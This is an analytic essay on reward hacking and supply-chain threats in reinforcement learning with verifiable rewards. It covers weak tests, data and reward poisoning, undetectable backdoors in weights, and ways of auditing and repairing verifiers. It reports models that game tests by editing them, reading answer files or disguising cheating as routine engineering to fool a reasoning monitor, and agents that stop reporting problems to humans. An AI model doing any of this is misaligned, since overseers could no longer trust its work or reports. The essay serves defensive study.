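In the `dedupe` example, the starting model passes 40% of the time, and C makes up 12.5% of its passing programs, so 35% of all responses are correct. The closest always-passing policy leaves C's share unchanged, so 87.5% of its responses are correct. But if training raises the pass rate to 60% and C's share to 50%, the reward rises by half while the share of correct responses falls to 30%. At a 60% pass rate, fewer responses are correct than at the start whenever C's share is above 41.7%.

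Moya and colleagues then work out when the share of errors grows. They treat training as a smooth climb along the exact gradient of the reward, with no sampling noise. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the directions in parameter space that most quickly raise the log-probability of correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses. The share of errors grows exactly when

$$(s_H-s_G)^{\top}(s_G-s_N)+q\,\|s_H-s_G\|^2>0.$$

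The term with $q$, called hack bias, is never negative. Accepted errors contribute to the gradient in proportion to how common they are, so common errors help reinforce themselves. The other term, called leakage, is positive if moving from rejected toward correct responses also favors accepted errors over correct responses. For example, shorter programs might pass more often because they contain fewer slips. Training would then make programs shorter, which favors C, the shortest passing program.

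Leakage can also be negative and outweigh the hack bias. In the simple policy with one score per program, C's share shrinks at first because C is rarer than the typical correct program. If A and C swapped starting frequencies, C's share would grow. Training can therefore make exploits of the same verifier error rarer or more common, depending on the starting model.

The condition describes one moment in training, and whether it holds can change at the next. It also leaves out clipping and the KL penalty. Evaluating it during an ordinary run requires knowing which accepted responses are wrong, so it is more useful for explaining failures than for detecting them. Moya and colleagues do report a language-model experiment in which reward rose while correctness fell.

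### What to record before and during training

Before training, an auditor can sample the starting model many times on a selection of training prompts and keep both the passing and the failing responses. The passing responses are samples from the always-passing policy closest to the starting model, so reading them gives a preview of training. If program C is among them, the tests need improving.

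For each feature of interest, such as a library, a language or a solution approach, the auditor should record how often it appears among all responses to a prompt and among the passing ones. If library A appears in 50% of all responses and 67% of passing ones, a trained model that uses it 67% of the time matches the prediction. If the trained model uses it 95% of the time, something else has added to the correlation's effect, perhaps clipping, the advantage of common solutions or an influence from other prompts. Repeating the run with other seeds would show whether the excess was luck.

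The sample has to be large enough for such comparisons. With 64 passing responses, a share of 67% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The correlations also need to be remeasured during training, because the policy's habits and pass rates change.

Conditioning on success can multiply a feature's share of responses by at most $1/p$, where $p$ is the prompt's pass rate. At a pass rate of 90%, a habit that appears in 1% of all responses can appear in at most 1.1% of passing ones. At a pass rate of 25%, it can reach 4%, and at 1% it could appear in every passing response. Responses to hard prompts therefore deserve the closest reading, since a few early successes can determine most of what the model learns from those prompts.

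## Judging what an attacker could do with unchecked behavior

Accidental features of the prompts, the tests or the starting model can lead training to favor program C over program A. An attacker who supplies any of these three could introduce such features deliberately. How much the attacker could achieve depends on what they control and on whether training gives the model any signal to learn the behavior they want.

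### Who supplies the parts of a training run

Developers buy much of their reinforcement learning material from other companies, usually in the form of environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model practices tasks. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* gives the example of a copy of PowerPoint with a rubric for grading the slides. For coding, vendors buy other companies' code projects, which contain real bugs and the engineers' fixes.

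This market is large and growing. Barber and Denain, in a newsletter from the research organization Epoch AI, cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. A manager at the data company Scale AI told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, that more than half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. Small firms can sell to many developers. Inc. Russia reports that the chief executive of Halluminate, a nine-person company that builds environments for financial work, says four of the five large American labs with closed models are paying customers.

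| Position | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Authors of public web pages | a little of the text used in pretraining |
| Supplier of starting weights | everything the model does before RLVR begins |
| Supplier of tasks | the prompts, and often the labels |
| Supplier of tests or checkers | which responses pass |
| Supplier of whole environments | the tasks, the verifier and the tools the model can use |
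| Anyone with access to the training code or machines | the updates, the random numbers and the finished weights |

One company can hold several of these positions. Scale AI's product page *Off-the-Shelf Frontier Data* offers coding tasks that come with their own environments and automated verifiers. The supplier can also be a stranger. Prime Intellect, which Will Brown and Johannes Hagemann represent in Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, runs a community hub for environments.

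The last position in the table includes employees and intruders. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes security researchers who gained unauthorized access to private models on a hosting platform because of faulty settings. It is the final report of a multi-year program on hidden behaviors in AI models, run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA.

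### Why a hidden change can cost no reward

The case for worrying about unchecked behavior goes like this:

1. A verifier computes its reward from certain properties of a response. Call these properties $z$, so that $R(x,y)=g(z)$. For `dedupe`, $z$ is three return values.
2. Suppose someone changes a policy in a way that leaves the distribution of $z$ the same on every training prompt. The distribution of rewards then stays the same too.
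3. The reward curve and the pass rates summarize those rewards, so they don't change either, apart from sampling noise.
4. A held-out evaluation that reads the same properties gives the same score too, unless the change affects those properties on the held-out prompts.

For example, a policy could write all its programs like Program E, which empties the caller's list, and pass any number of new tasks whose tests compare only return values. Likewise, it could write insecure code and pass any number of tasks whose tests check only functionality.

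The argument depends on its second step, and many changes that seem unrelated to a check still affect how often a policy passes, as language mixing did in DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Tampering that made the model slightly worse at coding, for example, would lower the reward. The argument also applies only to evaluations that check the same properties. A test that inspected the caller's list would catch program E. A normal reward curve is no evidence against this kind of tampering, but the argument doesn't show that anyone could make a model behave this way.

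### When someone chooses the input

Random tests limit the average failure rate, but an attacker can make that average irrelevant by choosing the input. Suppose a version of `dedupe` works correctly unless the list contains one particular 64-bit integer. There are about $1.8\times10^{19}$ such integers, so a list of five random ones has about a $2.7\times10^{-19}$ chance of containing the bad one. A tester who tried a billion of these lists every second for a year would have less than a 1% chance of finding the fault.

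Now suppose that ordinary users submit $n$ random lists and an attacker submits $k$ chosen ones. The expected number of failures is

$$n\,\epsilon+k\,s,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the failure rate on random inputs and $s$ is the failure rate on the attacker's inputs. With a trillion ordinary lists, the first term is about 0.0000003. If the attacker knows the number, $s$ is 1 and a hundred chosen lists cause a hundred failures. A thousand successful random tests would justify the claim that $\epsilon$ is below 0.30%, and that claim would be true. It has no bearing on $s$.

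A programmer who read this function would notice the odd number, but the same problem is harder to notice in a neural network, which has no equivalent line to read.

Models can pick up exploitable faults by accident, so an attacker doesn't always have to plant one. Reese and colleagues call these accidental faults "natural" trojans and give the example of a model that associates cows with grassy backgrounds. Finding such a fault may require access to the particular model. In the random-feature networks that D'Amour and colleagues analyzed, the shift aimed at one predictor barely affected another. An attacker who plants a fault doesn't have to search for one and can make it useless to anyone else.

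### A reward can't teach what it doesn't depend on

If programs with a hidden fault pass exactly as often as programs without it, the reward doesn't reveal the fault, but it doesn't reinforce it either. The fault's total advantage in GRPO averages zero, and keeping only the programs that pass doesn't change its share. A starting model that writes the fault into one program in a million would still do so about once in a million after training.

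Even if the fault helped programs pass, training could reinforce it only after the policy had produced it. The suppressed movie quote in Clay and colleagues' experiments is an example of this.

Chance and the clipping rule can still make an unchecked habit more common, as happened when Shao and colleagues trained models with random rewards. But the attacker doesn't choose which behavior becomes more common, and it tends to be one the model already shows often. A behavior that appears only under a rare condition is even harder to obtain this way, because the policy gets no direct practice in responding to a condition that training never includes.

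Because of this objection, we can't assume that training will fill the gaps in a weak test suite with whatever an attacker wants. The gaps only let a behavior survive. An attacker needs another source for the behavior, and there are three main candidates.

#### Correlation with passing

A supplier of tests can make responses with a particular feature pass more often. For example, the supplier could install an outdated version of one library on the test machine to push the model toward a different one. The reward in those tasks would then depend on the choice of library, so that choice would no longer be unchecked.

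This approach leaves traces in the training record. An auditor needs about 290 responses with a feature and 290 without it to detect a difference between pass rates of 80% and 70% four times out of five, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero produced 512 responses in every training step. But it is hard to know which feature to compare. An auditor who tests 1,000 harmless features at the usual 5% threshold will find about 50 that look suspicious by chance.

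#### The prompts

Training tasks can also carry the signal. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) installed a hidden trigger by poisoning less than 2% of the training data. They did not alter the verifier, and ordinary benchmark scores stayed about the same.

Poisoned tasks remain in the dataset, where people can read them. If 2% of the tasks are poisoned, a random sample of 149 has a 95% chance of including at least one. The reader still has to recognize it, and a smaller share of poisoned tasks would require a larger sample.

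Pretraining data is much harder to inspect. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* reports that a joint study by the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic found that about 250 documents were enough to install a hidden behavior. That number stayed roughly constant as models and their datasets grew. In a collection of a billion documents, a reader would need to sample about 12 million to have a 95% chance of seeing one of the 250. The models in the study only learned to output gibberish, so more complicated behavior may take a different number of documents.

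#### The starting weights

A behavior that is already in the starting model needs no further learning signal. This helps an attacker, because a reward that doesn't check the behavior creates no direct pressure to remove it. Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning stays fairly close to the starting model, which would also tend to preserve the behavior.

Laboratory experiments with other kinds of training support the same conclusion. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) describes one by Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo, in which a hidden behavior still worked about 40% of the time after substantial retraining on clean data for an unrelated task. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reports that the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear needed about an hour and less than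 $100 to make a publicly downloadable model reliably write vulnerable code.

Here the traces are in the weights, where they are hard to find. The teams in the IARPA program mainly used two methods. One looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters, and works best when the model is small and clean models are available for comparison. The other, which was arguably more successful but takes a lot of computation, searches for inputs that trigger the hidden behavior. Reese and colleagues judge that language models accept too many possible inputs for the traditional methods to be feasible, and that nobody can yet be certain of removing a hidden behavior without damaging the model.

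### Backdoors that no set of queries can reveal

Better search methods may not solve this problem completely. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to be able to change any application slightly so that the classifier approves it. The bank can test the classifier as often as it likes.

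The solution uses a digital signature, a standard cryptographic tool in which a secret key produces signatures and a public key checks them. The company adds a signature check to the classifier. The check normally has no effect, but it changes the output if part of an input is a valid signature for the rest. Only someone with the secret key can produce such an input, so the bank could not find one even if it saw the public key.

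The theorem is that if one-way functions exist, every training procedure has a backdoored counterpart that no efficient observer can detect by queries alone. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them. An observer is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. Seeing some of the attacker's inputs doesn't help the observer make new ones.

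The theorem also assumes that the attacker delivers the finished model and can build any mechanism into it. That assumption fits a supplier of weights but not someone who contributes a few coding tests. The theorem covers only what queries can reveal. Someone who inspected the model's internals might see the signature check, which this construction does not hide.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove a stronger result for one-layer networks with random features, similar to those that D'Amour and colleagues studied. An attacker who tampers only with the random numbers can plant a backdoor that no efficient observer can detect, even with the weights and the training data. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Unlike the first backdoor, this one has the weakness that anyone who sees it used once can use it again. Practical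 networks also undergo much more training after their random start, and Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept.

Further training doesn't necessarily remove a backdoor. "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that any network can be rewritten so that it computes the same function but gradient descent leaves it unchanged. A developer who tried RLVR on such a network would notice, because the reward would never improve. But the paper reports that most natural versions of its backdoor based on digital signatures survive gradient descent without this rewriting.

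### What poisoned data can't hide

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that an attacker who can only poison data is in a weaker position. If a secret rule decides which inputs trigger the hidden behavior, and the rule enters training only through the labels on the poisoned examples, the training process must learn the rule from those examples. A defender with as many labeled examples can run the same process and learn the rule too, so the attacker can't install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

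Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. With 10,000 poisoned examples of a simple secret rule, the attacker's models distinguished new triggering inputs from ordinary ones with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered the rule with 85% to 93% accuracy. With a rule based on a hard cryptographic problem, both sets of models stayed near 50%, about as accurate as guessing. The attacker's models had memorized many of their training examples but hadn't learned a rule that worked on new ones.

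This limits data suppliers, but it helps only a defender who has representative examples of the inputs that set off the behavior. Those might come from an investigation after an attack or from testers who try to provoke bad behavior, so a developer who doesn't suspect anything has none. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who write to the weights, tamper with the random numbers or optimize the poisoned inputs against the secret rule. The proof does extend to poisoned preference data for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and similar reasoning may cover some poisoned RLVR tasks, though Kaneko's experiments used only supervised fine-tuning.

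### When changing the rewards isn't enough

An attacker might instead change the rewards themselves. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) work out when this can succeed with little tampering in a linear Markov decision process. A Markov decision process describes an agent that moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards along the way. It is linear if the rewards and the probabilities of moving between states are linear functions of a list of features.

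The attacker wants the agent to follow a target policy and can alter each reward before the agent receives it. An attack counts as efficient if the total size of these alterations grows more slowly than the number of episodes $T$ and the agent still follows the target policy in nearly all of them.

To decide whether an attack can succeed with little total change to the rewards, one looks for altered reward parameters that make the target action better than every alternative by a margin $\epsilon$ in every state the target policy visits. The altered parameters must stay within a fixed size and leave the rewards for the target actions unchanged, so that the attacker has nothing to alter once the agent follows the target policy. Let $\epsilon^*$ be the largest margin that meets these conditions. The theorem is that such an attack exists exactly when $\epsilon^*>0$.

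In a simple case, an agent chooses once among action A, action B and an even mixture M, whose reward is always the average of the rewards for A and B.

| Action | True reward | Altered reward to favor A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| M | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.8 | 0 |

The attacker can favor A by lowering B's reward, which also lowers M's. But the attacker can't favor M over both A and B, because M's reward is the average of theirs, so at least one of them always has a reward at least as high. M's best possible margin is therefore zero.

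Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested the criterion on three simulated control tasks, using linear approximations that a neural network had learned. Attacks succeeded in 97% to 100% of the cases where the criterion predicted success, depending on the task and the measure, and failed in 88% to 95% of the cases where it predicted failure. The approximations varied between learning runs, and the guarantee doesn't extend to the original, nonlinear tasks. The theorem is also weaker when the margin is exactly zero, because the proof for that case covers only the kinds of alteration the calculation considers.

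Language models don't meet the linear assumption, so nobody can use this formula to certify an RLVR run. The formula does support the general point that a reward can steer a policy only if it separates the target from its rivals. Reward-equivalent policies have no margin between them under an untouched verifier, but a supplier who controls the tests may be able to create one. For example, programs A and C return different values on `[2, 1, 2]`, so a test on that input can favor either program. The theorem's protection exists only where shared features link the rewards of different actions.

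### What attackers have done outside the laboratory

The backdoor experiments on language models described above all took place in laboratories. Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers are "not currently being seen in the wild." Researchers applied the program's detection methods to models in public repositories and found no coordinated attacks on widely deployed systems.

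Cruder forms of tampering have occurred. Attackers have uploaded model files that run malicious code on the computer of anyone who opens them, which requires no hidden behavior in the model. Reese and colleagues also cite news reports that an intern at the technology company ByteDance allegedly sabotaged model training by changing code, though little about the case is public.

ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* describes how the Pravda network, a pro-Russian group of websites and social media accounts, tried to get AI models to repeat propaganda. Researchers later found popular chatbots citing websites associated with the network. These citations don't prove that the campaign changed any model's training, because a chatbot can also find a page through a live web search.

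The lack of known cases is some evidence of safety, but it is weak because the available detectors work poorly on large language models and a careful attacker would leave the usual scores unchanged. Attackers may have had little reason to tamper with models, because models write plenty of exploitable code on their own.

### Which suppliers matter most

Suppliers of starting weights deserve the most scrutiny. They can build in a complete behavior that the reward doesn't need to reinforce, they can in principle hide it with cryptography, and a single popular model can pass it on to many others. A lab that pretrains its own models doesn't depend on such a supplier, but people with access to its training code and machines have the same power over the weights. The lab also depends on web text it can't read in full.

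Suppliers of complete environments come next, because they control both the prompts and the rewards. They can make a behavior correlate with passing, and a small company may sell to several competing labs. Unlike a supplier of weights, they have to work through training, which leaves evidence in the tasks and pass rates. A supplier of tasks alone has fewer options and leaves evidence in text that the developer can read.

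A supplier who only writes weak tests can do the least alone. Weak tests matter more when combined with other tampering, because a behavior planted in the starting weights is more likely to survive training if no test penalizes it. The supplier of the weights and the supplier of the tests don't need to cooperate, and the one who wrote the tests may just have been careless. Redundant verifiers help only if they check different properties of the response.

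## Adding checks and finding what they still miss

An added check helps only if it rejects something that the existing checks accept. A second copy of the three `dedupe` tests, for example, would reject nothing new. If a response must pass two verifiers to earn the reward, and they accept the sets $A_1$ and $A_2$, the combined accepted set is the overlap, $A_1\cap A_2$.

Here are four checks that someone might add to the original tests, which all five example programs pass.

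| Added check | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `[2, 1, 2]` gives `[2, 1]` | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| The caller's list stays unchanged | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| `[[1], [1]]` gives `[[1]]` | pass | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| A million different integers take under ten seconds | fail | pass | pass | pass | fail |

The order check enforces the stated task, and the check that the function doesn't empty the user's list enforces something most users would assume. These two checks remove the faulty programs C and E. The checks on nested lists and speed sound just as sensible, but the task mentions neither. With all four checks, none of the five programs passes, although A, B and D do what the task asked.

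A check also removes only the pattern it detects. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, trained a model on multiple-choice medical questions and added two penalties to the answer check. One applies when the reasoning section resembles stock phrases such as "the correct answer is", and the other applies when too many words come before the reasoning section. A model could fill its reasoning with irrelevant medical facts, avoid both penalties, and still choose the right answer.

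### Two verifiers that each miss 10%

Suppose two verifiers each accept 100 out of 1,000 faulty responses. If their errors are independent, the second verifier accepts 10% of the 100 that got past the first, so 10 faulty responses (1%) pass both. If the errors coincide, all 100 pass both, and the second verifier has achieved nothing. In general,

$$\Pr(\text{both miss})=\Pr(\text{first misses})\times\Pr(\text{second misses}\mid\text{first misses}).$$

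Measuring the last factor requires running the second verifier on faulty responses that the first one accepted, because the second verifier's overall accuracy doesn't determine that factor.

Even with a joint miss rate of 1%, many accepted responses can be wrong if the policy is usually wrong. The table assumes that neither verifier rejects correct responses.

| Correct responses before checking | Wrong share of accepted responses, one verifier | Two verifiers, independent errors | Two verifiers, same errors |
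|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.1% | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| 1% | 90.8% | 49.7% | 90.8% |

These figures describe a fixed collection of faulty responses. The 1% figure does not apply to someone who knows both verifiers, because they will choose a fault that both miss every time. An attacker who wants to train a behavior into a model still needs some signal that teaches that behavior. Ordinary training also selects for faults that both verifiers miss, though less deliberately, because the only faulty responses it rewards are those that pass both.

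### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program, and a system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Engineers once hoped that the teams would make independent errors. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine each wrote a program from the same specification, without discussing the work with each other. The programs had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the screening wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with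 those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 127 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

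One Virginia program failed 323 times and one Irvine program 936 times. If their failures were independent, the expected number of shared failures would be 0.3, but the Irvine program failed on all 323 inputs that the Virginia program failed on. A system that compared their outputs might still have detected a problem, because two programs can fail on the same input with different wrong outputs.

The students had made some of the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give wrong results when the arithmetic has limited precision. More than one forgot that three points on a line can form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson thought the specification had not caused these mistakes. They also cautioned that the result came from one small program and did not prove N-version programming useless.

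In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed on the same input for 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Unlike Knight and Leveson, they traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

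Redundancy still helped. A single program failed on an average of 387 of the million random inputs, and a majority vote among three programs failed on an average of 131, so voting removed about two thirds of the failures. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have removed more than 99.9% of them, leaving an average of about 0.3.

Separate teams can produce correlated errors without communicating because some faults are harder to notice than others. Let $\theta(y)$ be the share of independently built verifiers that would miss the faulty response $y$. The average chance that two of them both miss a fault is

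$$\mathbb{E}[\theta^2]=(\mathbb{E}[\theta])^2+\mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

The variance is zero only if every fault is equally hard to notice. Suppose all verifiers catch the same 80% of faults, and half of them miss any given fault in the remaining 20%. One verifier then misses 10% of faults on average, and two together miss 5%, rather than the 1% they would miss if every fault were equally hard to notice.

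Testing can't settle whether errors are independent when failure rates must be extremely low. Butler and Finelli make this argument about safety-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in a million faulty responses gets past two verifiers, a tester would need about three million random faulty responses, with at least one verifier catching each of them.

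### Checks that reject right solutions

Each added verifier can also reject correct responses. If each one rejects 10% of them and these errors are independent, two verifiers together reject 19% and five reject 41%. If the verifiers all reject the same correct responses, the total stays at 10%. Correlation between verifiers' errors therefore helps when they reject correct responses, although it is harmful when they miss faults.

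Even prominent benchmarks have had many flawed tests. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. One reason was that models had likely seen the old tasks in training. Another was an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently. According to Useful Machines, 59.4% of these problems had serious faults in their tests or descriptions, and some of the tests rejected working solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full benchmark. The rate among the other 362 problems may well be lower, because OpenAI chose to audit problems that its model often failed.

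The replacement, SWE-bench Pro, had similar problems. In a later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken. The estimate covers several kinds of flaw. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes tasks that are too strict, too vague or misleading, and NeuronFeed reports that human reviewers flagged 9.4% of tasks because their tests covered too little.

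NeuronFeed also reports that the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% of all tasks must pass at least a third of the broken ones. Loose tests could explain some of these passes. Copying might explain others, since The Decoder mentions that some models had taken solutions from the projects' histories.

Training with a test that is too strict rewards behavior that nobody asked for. If a hidden test requires a function name that the task never gives, GRPO lowers the probability of correct programs that use another name. The policy then learns to guess or remember the original developers' choices. Checks on reasoning traces can also make a model worse at its tasks, as DeepSeek's language reward did to a small degree.

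### Testing a suite on many patches

Developers usually judge a new test suite by whether it fails on the faulty code and passes on one known repair, but a suite that does both can still accept wrong repairs or reject other correct ones. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPATCHTEST*, therefore collected 27,749 correct and 54,830 incorrect patches for 619 software tasks. AI agents of varying ability wrote most of the patches.

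For each task, a coding agent reads the problem description and writes a test suite. The researchers run the suite on the faulty code, the developers' repair and every patch in the two pools. They measure the share of incorrect patches it rejects, which is lower if the suite is too loose, and the share of correct patches it accepts, which is lower if the suite is too strict. In the most demanding measure, a task counts only if the suite accepts all the correct code and rejects all the incorrect code.

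| Model that wrote the tests | Incorrect patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Tasks with every verdict right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1% | 76.5% | 5.5% |

By the usual standard, GPT-5.6 Sol's suites succeeded on 59.3% of the tasks. They rejected more incorrect patches than those of any other model tested, but accepted only half of the correct ones. If suites like these were the only reward in RLVR, many correct patches would go unrewarded.

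The numbers in the last column are low partly because a test suite has to judge every candidate patch for a task correctly. Each task has 133 candidate patches on average, so a suite with an independent 99% chance of judging each one correctly would get them all right only 26% of the time. The researchers had also removed tasks for which most models could easily write tests.

One task concerned Caddy, a web server that failed to start if its default setting listed more than one network address. The official tests check the order of the addresses. GPT-5.6 Sol's test suite didn't, so it accepted a patch that the benchmark labels incorrect. The suite also required an error for an empty setting, which the official tests don't require, so it rejected a patch labeled correct. The problem description mentions neither requirement.

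The suite, then, may not have been wrong in either case. The labels come from the official tests, so a patch with a fault those tests miss counts as correct, and a suite that catches the fault loses credit. Lu, Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by removing tasks with visibly weak or overly specific tests, but could not eliminate it. A pool of patches shows how a suite differs from an existing standard, but someone still has to compare both with the task's requirements.

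### Repairing the tests during training

A developer can audit the tests before training, but a policy may later find gaps that the audit missed. Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, repair the tests while training continues:

1. The policy writes a group of programs, and the current tests score them as usual.
2. Automatic detectors examine the programs that passed. They look for signs of cheating, such as editing the tests or reading a file that contains the answers, and they rerun each program in a clean copy of the project.
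3. If a detector raises an alarm, the policy keeps its reward, but a second language model proposes a repair to the tests or their surroundings.
4. The repair takes effect only if it leaves the task unchanged, makes the suspicious program fail, and lets a reference solution and earlier clean solutions pass.

The last step protects correct programs from false alarms. If the suspicious program is correct, a repair that makes it fail should usually make the reference solution fail too. In two of the runs, this step rejected all 448 repairs prompted by false alarms.

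The researchers first showed a 4-billion-parameter model examples of both honest solutions and cheating, so that it knew how to exploit weaknesses in coding projects. They then trained it on 256 projects with planted weaknesses. Without repairs to these weaknesses, 36.9% of responses over the whole run were programs that passed the tests without solving the task. With repairs, including successful ones copied to similar projects, the figure was 0.06%. On 120 new tasks, the model genuinely solved 21.7% at least once in eight attempts (pass@8) without repairs and 46.7% with them.

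Each of these results comes from one run, and both runs used the same seed. The paper reports 20 runs, but they test different methods and settings, so they don't show how much the main result would vary if someone repeated it.

Most of the drop in cheating also came from having good detectors, whatever the researchers did with the flagged programs. Taking away the reward for these programs reduced cheating to 0.14%, and leaving them out of the training update reduced it to 0.23%. Repairing the tests had a clearer advantage on new tasks, where these two alternatives reached a pass@8 of 38.3% and 40.0%. The reward penalty affected more than ten times as many correct programs as cheating ones, mainly because slow but correct programs timed out in the clean rerun.

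Penalizing suspicious reasoning did not reduce cheating. When a language model read the full responses and removed the reward from those that appeared to cheat, cheating made up 39.6% of responses, slightly more than without protection. The policy had learned to describe cheating as routine engineering, in one case calling the copying of stored answers "preheating" a cache.

Repairs may also come too late. In another run, the researchers began repairing tests after a policy had learned to cheat. Cheating on the training tasks fell from 88.3% to zero within two steps, but on new tasks with unrepaired tests, the final model still cheated in 85.7% of its responses.

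### Faults that passing responses share

The detectors in the main comparison check for tampering, so they would miss program C, which computes the wrong thing. To catch such faults, Lu, Mao and colleagues added a form of differential testing. Their method compares passing programs in a group with one another, whereas PatchDiff compared each patch with the developers' repair. It generates five new inputs from the task description and runs the programs on them. If the outputs differ, the repair model writes a new test, using a reference solution to find the correct output.

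The team tried this on 32 projects that were secure against tampering but had only two or three example tests each. One task asked for a number that depends on an input $a$. The only examples with $a$ of the form $2^k-1$ were 3 and 7, for which the answer is 1, so the policy learned to return 1 for every such number. That is wrong for 15, where the answer is 5. Comparing programs exposed errors like this one and led to 88 additions to the tests. Over a 60-step run, 2.1% of responses passed without being correct, compared with 22.3% without this method. Performance on new tasks hardly changed.

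The comparison works only while passing programs give different outputs. If program C makes up half of the passing responses to a prompt, a random sample of 16 will almost certainly include both C and another program. If C makes up 99%, all 16 will be C about 85% of the time. A fault can therefore become harder to find as training makes it more common. When all the programs give the same output and it contradicts the task description, the system can flag it only if a separate audit detects the contradiction.

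Comparing the programs' outputs on the five untested inputs also misses any difference that those inputs don't reveal. A hidden fault triggered by only one particular 64-bit integer would almost never show up. Some differences, such as program E's side effect on the caller's list, don't affect the output at all.

Some unchecked behavior lies outside the training tasks. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work in teams of agents and rewarded the teams for their results. Throughout training, the agents almost always refused to take harmful actions in separate safety tests, but in two of three scenarios they became less likely to report problems to humans. The researchers suspect this happened because no reward depended on reporting, although they did not test this. Comparing the teams' work on the training tasks would not have revealed the change.

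### Choosing the next check

A developer can't add every possible check, so it makes sense to start with the one that prevents the most harm for the correct work it rejects. For each candidate, one can estimate

$$\text{value}=h\,s\,d-c\,r.$$

Here $s$ is the share of currently accepted responses that show the unwanted behavior, $h$ is the harm each of these responses would do, and $d$ is the fraction of them that the new check would reject. The loss from adding the check depends on $r$, the share of currently accepted responses that are correct but would fail it, and on $c$, the loss from rejecting one such correct response.

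These shares should be calculated only from responses that pass the existing checks, because even an accurate new verifier has a value of zero if it rejects only what the old ones already reject.

Sampling the starting model's passing responses gives a first estimate of $s$. In the earlier `dedupe` example, programs A, B, C and D made up 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 12.5% of the passing responses. Program E never appeared, but if the sample contained 300 passing responses, its true share could still be as high as about 1%. The table uses that upper limit for E, invented values for harm, and a penalty of 1 for each correct program lost. It assumes that each check catches every instance of the behavior it targets.

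| Added check | Behavior's share $s$ | Harm $h$ | Correct programs rejected $r$ | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the output | 12.5% | 10 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Caller's list unchanged | at most 1% | 50 | 0 | at most 0.5 |
| Nested lists | 50% | 0.1 | 37.5% | −0.325 |
| Speed on a million integers | 50% | 0.2 | 50% | −0.4 |

The order check comes first. The check on the caller's list comes next, even though program E hasn't appeared in the sample, because losing a customer list would be serious and the check rejects no correct programs. If users often had a million items, slow programs would do much more harm, and the speed check could move to the top. The developer should then add speed to the task description, so that the policy has a fair chance of meeting the new requirement.

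The developer has to estimate the shares again during training and after each new check. A low share in ordinary samples does little to rule out behavior that someone may have planted deliberately, so the developer has to judge how likely such behavior is based on who supplied the starting model and the training tasks.
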